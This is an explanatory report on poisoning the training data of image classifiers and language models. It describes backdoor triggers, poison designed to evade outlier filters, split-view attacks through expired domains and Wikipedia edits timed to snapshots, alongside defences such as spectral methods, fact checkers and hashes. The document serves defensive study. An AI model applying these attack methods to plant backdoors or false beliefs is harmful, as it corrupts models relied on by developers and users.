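The method works if the poisoned examples lie far enough from the clean ones to determine the direction of greatest variation. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added a small mark to images from one class and labeled them as another. In their main results, one round of removal left at most 7 poisoned images when there were 500 to start with, and at most 57 when there were 250. After retraining, the mark changed the model's answer hardly more often than it changed a clean model's.

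Sometimes the direction of greatest variation reflects a natural difference among the clean images, and the method then removes the wrong ones. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by first reducing the number of dimensions and estimating the average and spread of the clean data with a robust method, which a small share of bad points cannot distort much. It then rescales the representations so that the clean data vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. Any extra variation that remains in a direction probably comes from the poison. SPECTRE scores each example on several such directions together and again removes 1.5 times as many examples as are expected to be poisoned.

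The table shows the attack success rate after each defence, for an attack that changed a single pixel.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older methods made the attack stronger. The spectral method did so by removing clean images and leaving the poison. It also works poorly when the poisoned images have the correct label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones, in which the method flagged 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poison, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

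SPECTRE removed all the correctly labelled poison in tests by Hayase and colleagues, but did much worse when Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran it on six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. In all six, the retrained model was at least six percentage points less accurate on images with the trigger than on clean images, and in four the gap was more than 30 points.

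### What web text lacks

Perplexity and word-frequency filters can run on any text, but activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE were designed for labelled classification data, and web pages have no labels. The label makes the poison stand out because, when an attacker labels a picture of a truck as a deer, only the trigger explains the label, so training pushes the network to represent the trigger strongly. Next-token training puts much less pressure on a model to represent all the pages containing a trigger similarly.

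Labels also divide the data into manageable groups. Without them, the largest differences between web pages are likely to be natural ones, such as language or subject. Spectral signatures still worked after Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, and activation clustering worked on a merged class of handwritten sevens, eights and nines, but those classes are far less varied than the web. A developer could sort pages by topic and treat the topics as labels, though the poison would no longer contradict its label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still describes the spectral signature method, by then seven years old, as working through the training set one label at a time.

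Scale is a further problem. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate poisoned from clean data if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least

6σ² ÷ ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If 10% of the data is poisoned, the condition requires the two groups' averages to be about 7.7σ apart. For 250 documents in a billion, the required distance is about 4,900σ. Planting ten times as many documents would reduce it to about 1,550σ, which helps the defender but not nearly enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might work at smaller distances. Still, the guarantee gets weaker as the corpus grows, while the number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same.

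These methods also require training a model on the untrusted data, then cleaning the data and training again. Training twice takes little compute for an image classifier but a lot for a large language model. A developer could get the representations from a small model instead, but poison that stands out in one model's representations may not stand out in another's.

### A test on crowdsourced examples

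Some outlier detectors for text do not need class labels. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three of them on data that the public might contribute to a company's model. The poison was meant to make the model reveal other contributors' questions. In each poisoned example, the prompt requested a question on some topic, and the answer was an ordinary mathematics question. With 100 of these added to 5,040 clean examples, an attacker could recover 8.4% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.4%.

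The three detectors define normal text differently. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a model on prediction tasks made from the text itself, and SIK converts numerical summaries of the text into a form in which isolated points stand out. Furukawa and Oprea ran each detector on the requests alone, the answers alone, and both together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples, matching the share that was poisoned. They also had a language model judge the quality and safety of each example.

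Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best, CVDD on the answers alone, found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. SIK on the answers found 2%, which is what flagging examples at random would achieve. The language-model judge found 4%.

DATE seems to have done better on the requests, finding 40% of the poison, but only 2% of what it flagged was poisoned. Furukawa and Oprea had removed duplicates first, and judging by these figures, the poisoned requests probably had only about five different wordings, of which DATE caught two. If so, counting repeated requests might have exposed the attack better than any of the detectors did, at least until the attacker varied the wording.

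Poison made up about 2% of this dataset, tens of thousands of times the share in the one-billion-document example, and the clean data covered a single subject. Both facts should have made the poison easier to find. The detectors failed because the poisoned examples were normal mathematics questions that were harmful only when paired with a request.

### When a backdoor is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector must rely on assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered dataset tended to classify anything with a hat as a cat. The hat was a backdoor, but the same dataset could have come from unaltered photographs of cats wearing hats. A detector that uses only the data must produce the same result in both cases, so it will either miss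 the attack or flag legitimate photographs.

Backdoors can arise without an attacker. ImageNet models learn to associate tennis balls so strongly with one label that adding a ball to another picture can change their prediction. Activation clustering does not reliably detect such natural triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the method's scores for sets of clean images overlapped with those for sets that included images with natural triggers. In web text, the words "lorem ipsum" usually come before meaningless Latin filler, so a model can learn to produce nonsense after them, as with the gibberish backdoor.

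Every defence therefore depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poison separates from clean data in the model's representations, but an attacker can design poison that does not. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat, or that the poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data, which may be false if their labels are correct.

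Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with some feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor raises g from low to high with few examples, so s must be large at some point during that rise. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

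They prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem, provided that the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin and that a linear formula predicts accurately enough how each training example affects the model's outputs. Finding the exact solution is impractical, so they use an approximate search. On eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76% with no defence. Removing the examples that scored highest in the search and retraining raised it to between 83% and 85%.

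To estimate the effects, however, they trained 100,000 small models for each version, which nobody could do with large language models. The assumption also failed at first in one version, because that version had so much poison that a few more poisoned examples made no difference. They had to train on smaller samples of the data to fix this.

The proof covers only cases where these assumptions hold. The claim that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features is supported by the hat and tennis-ball examples rather than by a theorem, but the logic applies equally to text. Detection may still be possible, because a developer may have information that is not in the documents, such as who posted them.

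### Attackers who plan for the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can design poisoned data to keep the removal rate below 90%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to evade five outlier detectors. One detector measured a point's distance from the centre of its class, and another measured that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The other three measured the model's loss on the point, how poorly the point fitted the main directions of variation in the data, and the point's distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour. Each detector removed the most unusual 5% of each class.

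Koh and colleagues evaded some detectors by placing the poisoned points close together. Six nearly identical points are one another's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks isolated. Their loss is also lower, because fitting a cluster reduces a model's total loss more than fitting a single stray point. Clustering works less well against the distance-to-centre detectors, because a few points barely move a class's centre. For these, Koh and colleagues calculated which points would do the most damage while staying within the permitted distance.

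Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five detectors was used. The detectors stopped all the older attacks tested, which weren't designed to evade them, so a developer who had tested only against those attacks would have thought the detectors worked.

They also proved that bunching the poisoned points together need not weaken an attack. Suppose the filter's limits are fixed and the filter accepts any point that lies between two points it accepts. Then, for two common kinds of linear classifier with two classes, copies of just two distinct points, one in each class, can produce any model that a more varied set of poisoned points could. Removing duplicates does not fully prevent this, because the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

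These results cover only simple classifiers and an attacker who wanted to increase errors in general rather than plant a backdoor. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Success depends on the dataset too, since one type of attack hardly affected a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. The poisoned texts were lists of word counts that only had to fool the detectors, and they might not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

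Someone poisoning web text knows much less about the rest of the corpus, but can obtain many of the filters. Anyone can download a language model, measure the perplexity of a draft and rewrite it until the score looks normal. More elaborate defences have failed too. The fine-tuning attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) survived all 11 data-level defences tested in the paper.

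## Can a language model or a fact check read documents for poison?

Outlier detectors miss false statements written in ordinary prose. Catching them requires reading each document and judging its content, which a language model can do. But training a model on a token takes only about three times as much computation as having it read the token, so if the judge were as large as the model being trained, reading the whole corpus would add about a third to the training computation. To reduce this, a word list or small classifier can check every document first, so that the large model judges only the ones flagged. If 8% are flagged, the large model adds less than 3% to the training computation.

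### Filtering out a known subject

Screening for a subject chosen in advance takes a manageable amount of compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that know little about the biology relevant to biological weapons, even after someone fine-tunes them to learn it. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The resulting blocklist had about 6,000 terms, and the corpus they screened had over 400 million documents, according to the *Deep Ignorance* blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. A simple text search passed the 91.6% of documents that contained fewer than two of the terms. The researchers sent the rest to ModernBERT, a small classifier they had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples.

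The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. On questions whose answers could not be guessed from the list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still resisted relearning the subject after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and their other abilities did not suffer. But O'Brien and colleagues did not prioritize precision. For both main filtered models, they deleted every pretraining document that the blocklist flagged, and used the classifier only on the smaller, higher-quality dataset that came afterwards.

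Anthropic tried something similar with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, scored 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned it with the small model.

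A new model trained on the filtered data answered 30.8% of questions about dangerous knowledge correctly, down from 33.7% without filtering. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues also tried adding Sonnet as a second-stage judge. This combination filtered worse than the small model alone, and a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents Sonnet had judged well. A judge's score on synthetic examples is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a real corpus.

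Filtering a known subject may work even better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 follow-up, removed medical text token by token instead of deleting whole documents. It reports that its 1.8-billion-parameter models learned medicine as slowly as if each unit of computation were 7,000 times less effective, and that the slowdown grew with model size.

### Poison has no fixed subject

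These filters work because the developer can name the subject and collect examples of it. A developer looking for poison does not know whether the attacker wrote about vaccines, printers or a software library. Deleting 8% of the corpus to remove one subject is tolerable, but nobody can do that for every subject an attacker might choose.

A poison filter also has to miss very few documents. Anthropic's filter was useful even though the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to install their gibberish backdoor. Unlike people who write virology papers, poisoners are also trying to get past the filter.

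The developer could instead give the judge a general instruction, such as to flag anything that someone might have planted to mislead a model. The judge can then catch a poisoned document only if the text shows some sign of bad intent. Some poison gets through even when the instruction describes exactly how the attack works. Checking for false statements is a better-defined task, at least in a field with good reference works.

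### False medical articles

Alber and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of false medical statements in training data (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). They chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications from The Pile, a public training corpus. About 4.5% of the corpus's documents mention these topics, according to TechSpot. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false articles about the topics, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with them, in one field at a time. Models trained on the altered corpus made more false statements about the targeted topics and also produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

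The researchers then tested a smaller amount of poisoned data. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost five dollars to generate. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at that amount.

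Clinicians judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) contrasts this design with the usual practice of testing only the altered fact. The evidence at the lowest dose is not overwhelming. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Carew also notes that the study used only one training corpus.

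The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. Neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning on instructions repaired them.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Their estimate keeps the poisoned share of the training data constant. Far fewer articles might be enough if false beliefs behave like the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, but Souly and colleagues did not test beliefs.

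As a defence, Alber and colleagues built a fact checker around a knowledge graph, a database that links entries such as drugs and diseases by relations such as "treats". It finds the medical terms in a passage and looks for a matching relation in the graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and about four fifths of the passages it flagged were harmful, for an F1 score of 0.857, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says the checker runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware.

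The researchers ran this check on the answers of models that had already been poisoned. They did not test whether it could find the 2,000 articles in the corpus.

### Running the fact check on documents

A newer system called FAITH shows what such a check involves. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built it to score chatbot answers in four steps:

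1. A language model, GPT-4o, breaks the answer into single claims, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis".
2. The program matches the terms in each claim to entries in the Unified Medical Language System, which contains 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relations. If it can't match a term, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two entries and gives the claim a score between −1 and 1. Short paths through specific concepts count for more, as do relations that resemble the one in the claim.
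4. It averages the scores of all the claims.

Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores correlated at 0.70 with their ratings, where 1 would be perfect. FAITH was less reliable at finding the particular error. In flawed answers, the claim that clinicians marked as worst was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 84% of the time.

The first step is hard to run on a whole corpus because a large language model has to read every document, and FAITH prompts it several times. A developer would have to limit the check to subjects chosen in advance, such as Alber and colleagues' 60 topics. A program that needs less computation could extract the claims, but Zhou and colleagues found that a standard non-neural tool for picking out medical concepts did worse than every language model they tried.

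Web pages are also longer than chatbot answers. Since FAITH averages its scores, one false claim in a long, accurate article would hardly change the result. The developer could judge each page by its worst claim instead, but that produces more false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, a page with 50 independent true claims has a 40% chance of being flagged:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.40

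Because poisoned pages are rare, the check would also flag far more sound pages than poisoned ones. If half of the passages in Alber and colleagues' test were harmful, their results imply that the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, a check of a million sound medical pages and 2,000 poisoned articles would catch about 1,840 of the articles and flag some 210,000 sound pages. Deleting a fifth of the sound medical text might do more harm than the poison. The check makes more sense for a model's answers, where a false alarm only leads to a second look.

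### Six models against three people

Language models can judge text on any subject, including subjects that no knowledge graph covers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested how well models judge the output of Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers. They gave six models the 322 documents that their three annotators had read, along with the annotators' definitions of each kind of defect.

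They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as many times as it actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

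The best model, Kimi-K2, agreed with the human majority on 80% of documents. That sounds good, but Kimi-K2 called 59.6% of the documents defective and the humans 68.0%, so chance alone would give agreement on 53%:

p_e = (0.596 × 0.680) + (0.404 × 0.320) ≈ 0.53

κ = (0.80 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.57

The other models scored between 0.16 and 0.56. The three annotators agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.92 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, so difficulty for human readers does not explain the models' low scores.

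The same figures imply that Kimi-K2 caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. That false positive rate is far too high for screening a corpus, although it comes from Poison Fountain's own output and could be lower on normal web pages. Three models came close to the human figure for how many documents were defective but flagged different documents, so comparing only the totals would have misled a developer.

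All six models found misused functions and broken logic less often than the annotators did. The annotators found misuse in 40.4% of the documents, while no model found it in more than 28.6%. Finding these defects requires following the whole document. The models came closer to the annotators on false facts and invented functions, which can show up in a single line. The researchers did not tune their prompt, and stronger models might do better. But stronger models usually cost more to run, and the developer has a lot of text to check.

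Even a perfect error detector would flag many honest mistakes, and it is unclear how much harm scattered errors do. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtering by adding false biology to the training data. They had Claude rewrite scientific documents, and one version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The added documents did not substantially suppress the models' knowledge, and some models scored higher on biology questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that errors introduced one document at a time did not form a coherent false belief.

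Poison Fountain's errors may be equally ineffective at teaching a particular falsehood. Each defect the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 collected documents. An attacker who wants a model to believe something would repeat the claim, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues did with their printer comparisons. Repetition across documents may therefore be a better warning sign than an error in a single document, but a judge that reads one document at a time can't detect it.

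### Checking code

Programs can test some properties of code without anyone having to judge it. The simplest test checks whether the code follows the grammar of its language, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code does.

Another test is whether the libraries and functions that the code uses exist, but a filter that deleted files failing this test would remove real code at least as often as poison. A lookup would expose one of Poison Fountain's samples, which imports "JSONRPCErrorError", a real name with "Error" doubled. But real code often fails too, because it refers to private or missing libraries. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not find the imported libraries in 3.0% of cases for Poison Fountain and 10.0% for The Stack, a corpus of real code. Among Python files that use the language's standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's and 3.8% of The Stack's referred to a name that does not exist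 in it.

A broader list of known names does not solve this. The researchers built one from half of The Stack, and it marked 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half as invented.

The more common defects in Poison Fountain's code are misuses of real functions. In one sample, two branches are swapped, so the program writes an empty value when it has data and tries to write data when it has none. Running the program could reveal the mistake, but only if the developer knows what the output should be.

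Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend checking how programs behave, but did not try it. Much of the code on the web comes without tests, and many files belong to larger projects and cannot run alone. The developer would also have to run each program in isolation in case it is malicious. A language model could write the missing tests, but it would first have to work out what the code was meant to do, which is the kind of judgement the six models were worst at. Passing those tests would also not show that a program is safe, because code with a security hole can produce the right output every time.

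### Opinions, disputes and new facts

A fact check can't assess a claim that HP printers are better than Epson printers, because there is no fact to compare it with. A language model judge could flag one-sided comparisons, but honest product reviews are one-sided too. If the developer deleted every one-sided comparison, the training data would lose much of what people write about products.

When a claim is disputed, the developer has to choose a side. Medical reference works record the current consensus, which changes. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, a database of medical research, contains treatments that better evidence has since replaced. An old article recommending one of these treatments may accurately record the consensus of its time. An article debunking a vaccine myth also has to state the myth, so a program that extracts individual claims could mistake the correction for the error.

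Language models and knowledge graphs can't distinguish facts newer than their own data from invented ones. One Poison Fountain document gives advice for "Python 3.20+", a version that did not exist when the annotators read it. A language model trained a year or two before some future release could not tell whether that release's version number was real. Similarly, FAITH would label any claim about a new drug unverifiable if the drug was missing from its knowledge graph. Deleting unverifiable claims also removes new facts the model should learn, but keeping them lets an attacker plant false claims about new subjects. Searching the web for confirmation helps only if the attacker has not planted the claim there as well.

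A misleading account can also contain accurate details. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a Qwen3.5 model on passages that combined either number with either "charges" or "arrests for arson". When the passages referred to arson arrests, the models asserted that such arrests had happened in 7 of 12 answers with the correct number and 8 of 12 with the inflated one. When the passages referred to charges, the models never asserted this, whichever number the passages used.

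A program that checked the number against police records would therefore have passed text that taught the false story. The experiment was small, and the passages made up a much larger share of the training text than an attacker could expect in pretraining. A careful judge might also have noticed the wording.

An attacker can poison training data without false statements by planting hundreds of accurate reports of one aircraft maker's accidents and none of its rival's. A fact checker would find no errors in these reports. The bias lies in which reports the attacker chose, so screening that checks each document separately would miss it.

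## What can a document's source reveal that its text cannot?

Hundreds of accurate reports about one aircraft maker's accidents each look harmless, but together they look suspicious if a developer knows that they all came from websites registered in the same week. Registration dates are part of a document's provenance, which an attacker cannot change by rewriting the text. An attacker can, however, use a reputable source. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two cheap ways to do this, and official guidance has since adopted most of the remedies it proposed.

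### Pages that change after someone has checked them

Maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the images from those addresses, so whoever controls an address can replace the image after the maintainer has seen it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

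Domain names are leased, so once an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and take control of its addresses. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, identified the expired ones and checked what they cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any one of these datasets. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures. The table shows how much of five datasets was exposed.

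| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

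Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of these datasets and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded the data. They answered every request with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials.

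Text corpora are less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain later cannot alter the archived copy. The buyer can still add pages to the next crawl, and a filter that accepts pages based on the domain's long, clean history will accept the new owner's pages too.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Developers train on downloaded snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia makes these snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Anyone can edit an article, and volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "frontrunning".

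The attacker has to know when the program will copy a given article. A snapshot takes nearly a day, and the program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An article's place in the schedule therefore hardly changes from one snapshot to the next:

t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time when the new snapshot starts, and the bracketed term is how long the program took to reach the article in the previous snapshot. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues also found, in 18 months of edit records, that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these two results, they conservatively estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would reach an English snapshot. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison, with rates of up to 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable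 snapshots.

At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot. This estimate doesn't account for attackers who try the same article repeatedly, or for Wikipedia blocking the accounts, which it would probably do after noticing a campaign of that size. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so nobody has measured the true rate. Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus (0.067% of the documents behind Olmo 3, according to Graf and colleagues), but that is little protection against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents.

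### What a hash proves

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, and there is no known practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The maintainer publishes a hash next to each address. The download program computes the hash again and discards any file whose hash does not match.

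Checking each downloaded file against its original hash prevents split-view poisoning, as long as the maintainer computed the hashes before the attack. But it also discards every file that changed for an innocent reason. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of CC-3M with a new one from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the available images, even though there was no sign of an attack. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes such as resizing, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

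Hashes also don't help if nobody checks them. Two of the older datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, who then published image hashes for six datasets. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. Three large datasets released later still had no hashes.

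For Wikipedia, they proposed two changes to the snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when to strike. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the program spread its copying randomly over 24 hours, it would protect about 90% of articles:

1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.90

The second change is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot by a factor of five. These figures come from past edit records, not a trial. Both changes would take little effort, but an attacker could get around either one by using a second account to restore the edit, choosing articles that few people watch, or making changes that moderators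 do not recognise as malicious.

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but the file could already have been poisoned by then. If Wikipedia published the hash of a snapshot that contained a malicious edit, every exact copy of that snapshot would pass the check.

The same problem arises when the attacker is the publisher. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents through their post-training, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. A developer who downloads such a dataset and checks its hash learns only that it arrived exactly as the attacker uploaded it.

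Digital signatures also identify the publisher, but this helps only while the publisher controls its own credentials. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages under a Red Hat name, with signatures meant to certify the packages' integrity. Signatures on training datasets have the same weakness.

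### Checks for ordinary web pages

Hashes require a trusted original and delayed snapshots require a team of moderators, but most of the web has neither. Graf and colleagues simulated comment injections, and about 0.13% of the attempts ended up in the finished corpus. They suggest three checks that use a page's structure and history, but did not test any of them.

The first is to treat user comments separately from the rest of the page, either by deleting them before text extraction or by filtering them on their own. This helps because quality filters otherwise score the whole page, and a planted comment survives if the article around it is fine, which it usually is. It should also affect little of the data, since only 3.4% of crawled pages had comments. But Graf and colleagues found comments by looking for the code of known comment platforms, so this method could miss comments on sites that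 use their own systems. On forums and question-and-answer sites, users' posts are also the main content, so deleting them would remove a lot of useful text, while keeping them would still give attackers a place to post.

Their second suggestion is to flag pages where anyone can post without logging in, or give them less weight in training. Judging by their counts, this would affect under 1% of crawled pages. An attacker could respond by registering accounts, which is slower but not very difficult.

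The third check compares copies of the same page from successive crawls and treats pages with new user-submitted text as riskier. But web pages change often. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M's images with the originals about nine months after its release, roughly 183 million of the 408 million had changed noticeably. An active comment section changes with every crawl, so this check would flag many harmless discussions.

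Checking for both a change in content and a change of owner narrows the search a great deal. To look for real split-view attacks, Carlini and colleagues searched CC-3M for domains that hosted more than ten images, had changed at least one of them and had a new registration date. Comparing the images by appearance produced one match, a domain that a reseller had bought and filled with adverts. Comparing exact hashes added two more, where the registration had lapsed but the owner had not changed. Three matches are few enough to investigate by hand. But the search found no attacks, so we cannot tell from it how many real attacks such a check would catch. The check would also miss planted comments, because the site's owner stays the same.

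Some poisoners publicly disclose the addresses where their tools run, and an AI developer could put those addresses on a blocklist. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 931,640 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI, and found threads where people announced new anti-AI tools and disclosed such addresses. Poison Fountain's developer discusses the service in a forum devoted to it. The 564 poisoned documents the researchers found in Common Crawl all came from three disclosed addresses, so a blocklist of those addresses would have removed them before training. This shows that a blocklist can catch poisoned documents, but not what share of them it would catch overall.

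The share could be small, because volunteers relay Poison Fountain's text through their own websites, so it can appear under ordinary addresses that nobody has disclosed. An attacker with a specific aim is also unlikely to announce an address on Reddit. Someone who opens a volunteer's site in a browser may see nothing unusual. Hashes of known poisoned pages would not help either, because no two of Poison Fountain's responses match. A developer could request a page twice within a few minutes and check whether the main text is completely different. That might expose such services, at least until they started storing their responses and reusing them, but it would double the cost of crawling.

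### What governments ask developers to record

All of these checks require someone to have kept the address, the date and the original page. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises developers to keep a signed database of their training data to which entries can only be added, so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. It also advises that whoever changes a file sign the new version, and that developers verify the database's certificate before each training run and stop the run if the check fails.

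A record of where each document came from and who handled it would be most useful after an incident. A developer who has found one poisoned document could look up what else came from the same site or was handled by the same employee, and remove those documents before training the next model.

For listed and snapshotted datasets, the agencies recommend the remedies of Carlini and colleagues, and add that maintainers should periodically download their own datasets again to look for changes. For web crawls, they suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. They do not recommend web crawls for organisations without the resources to check them, at least until some "trust infrastructure" exists. Few developers of language models could follow that advice, since crawls supply most of their text. The agencies' guidance is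 voluntary, and they concede that it is impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering out malicious data.

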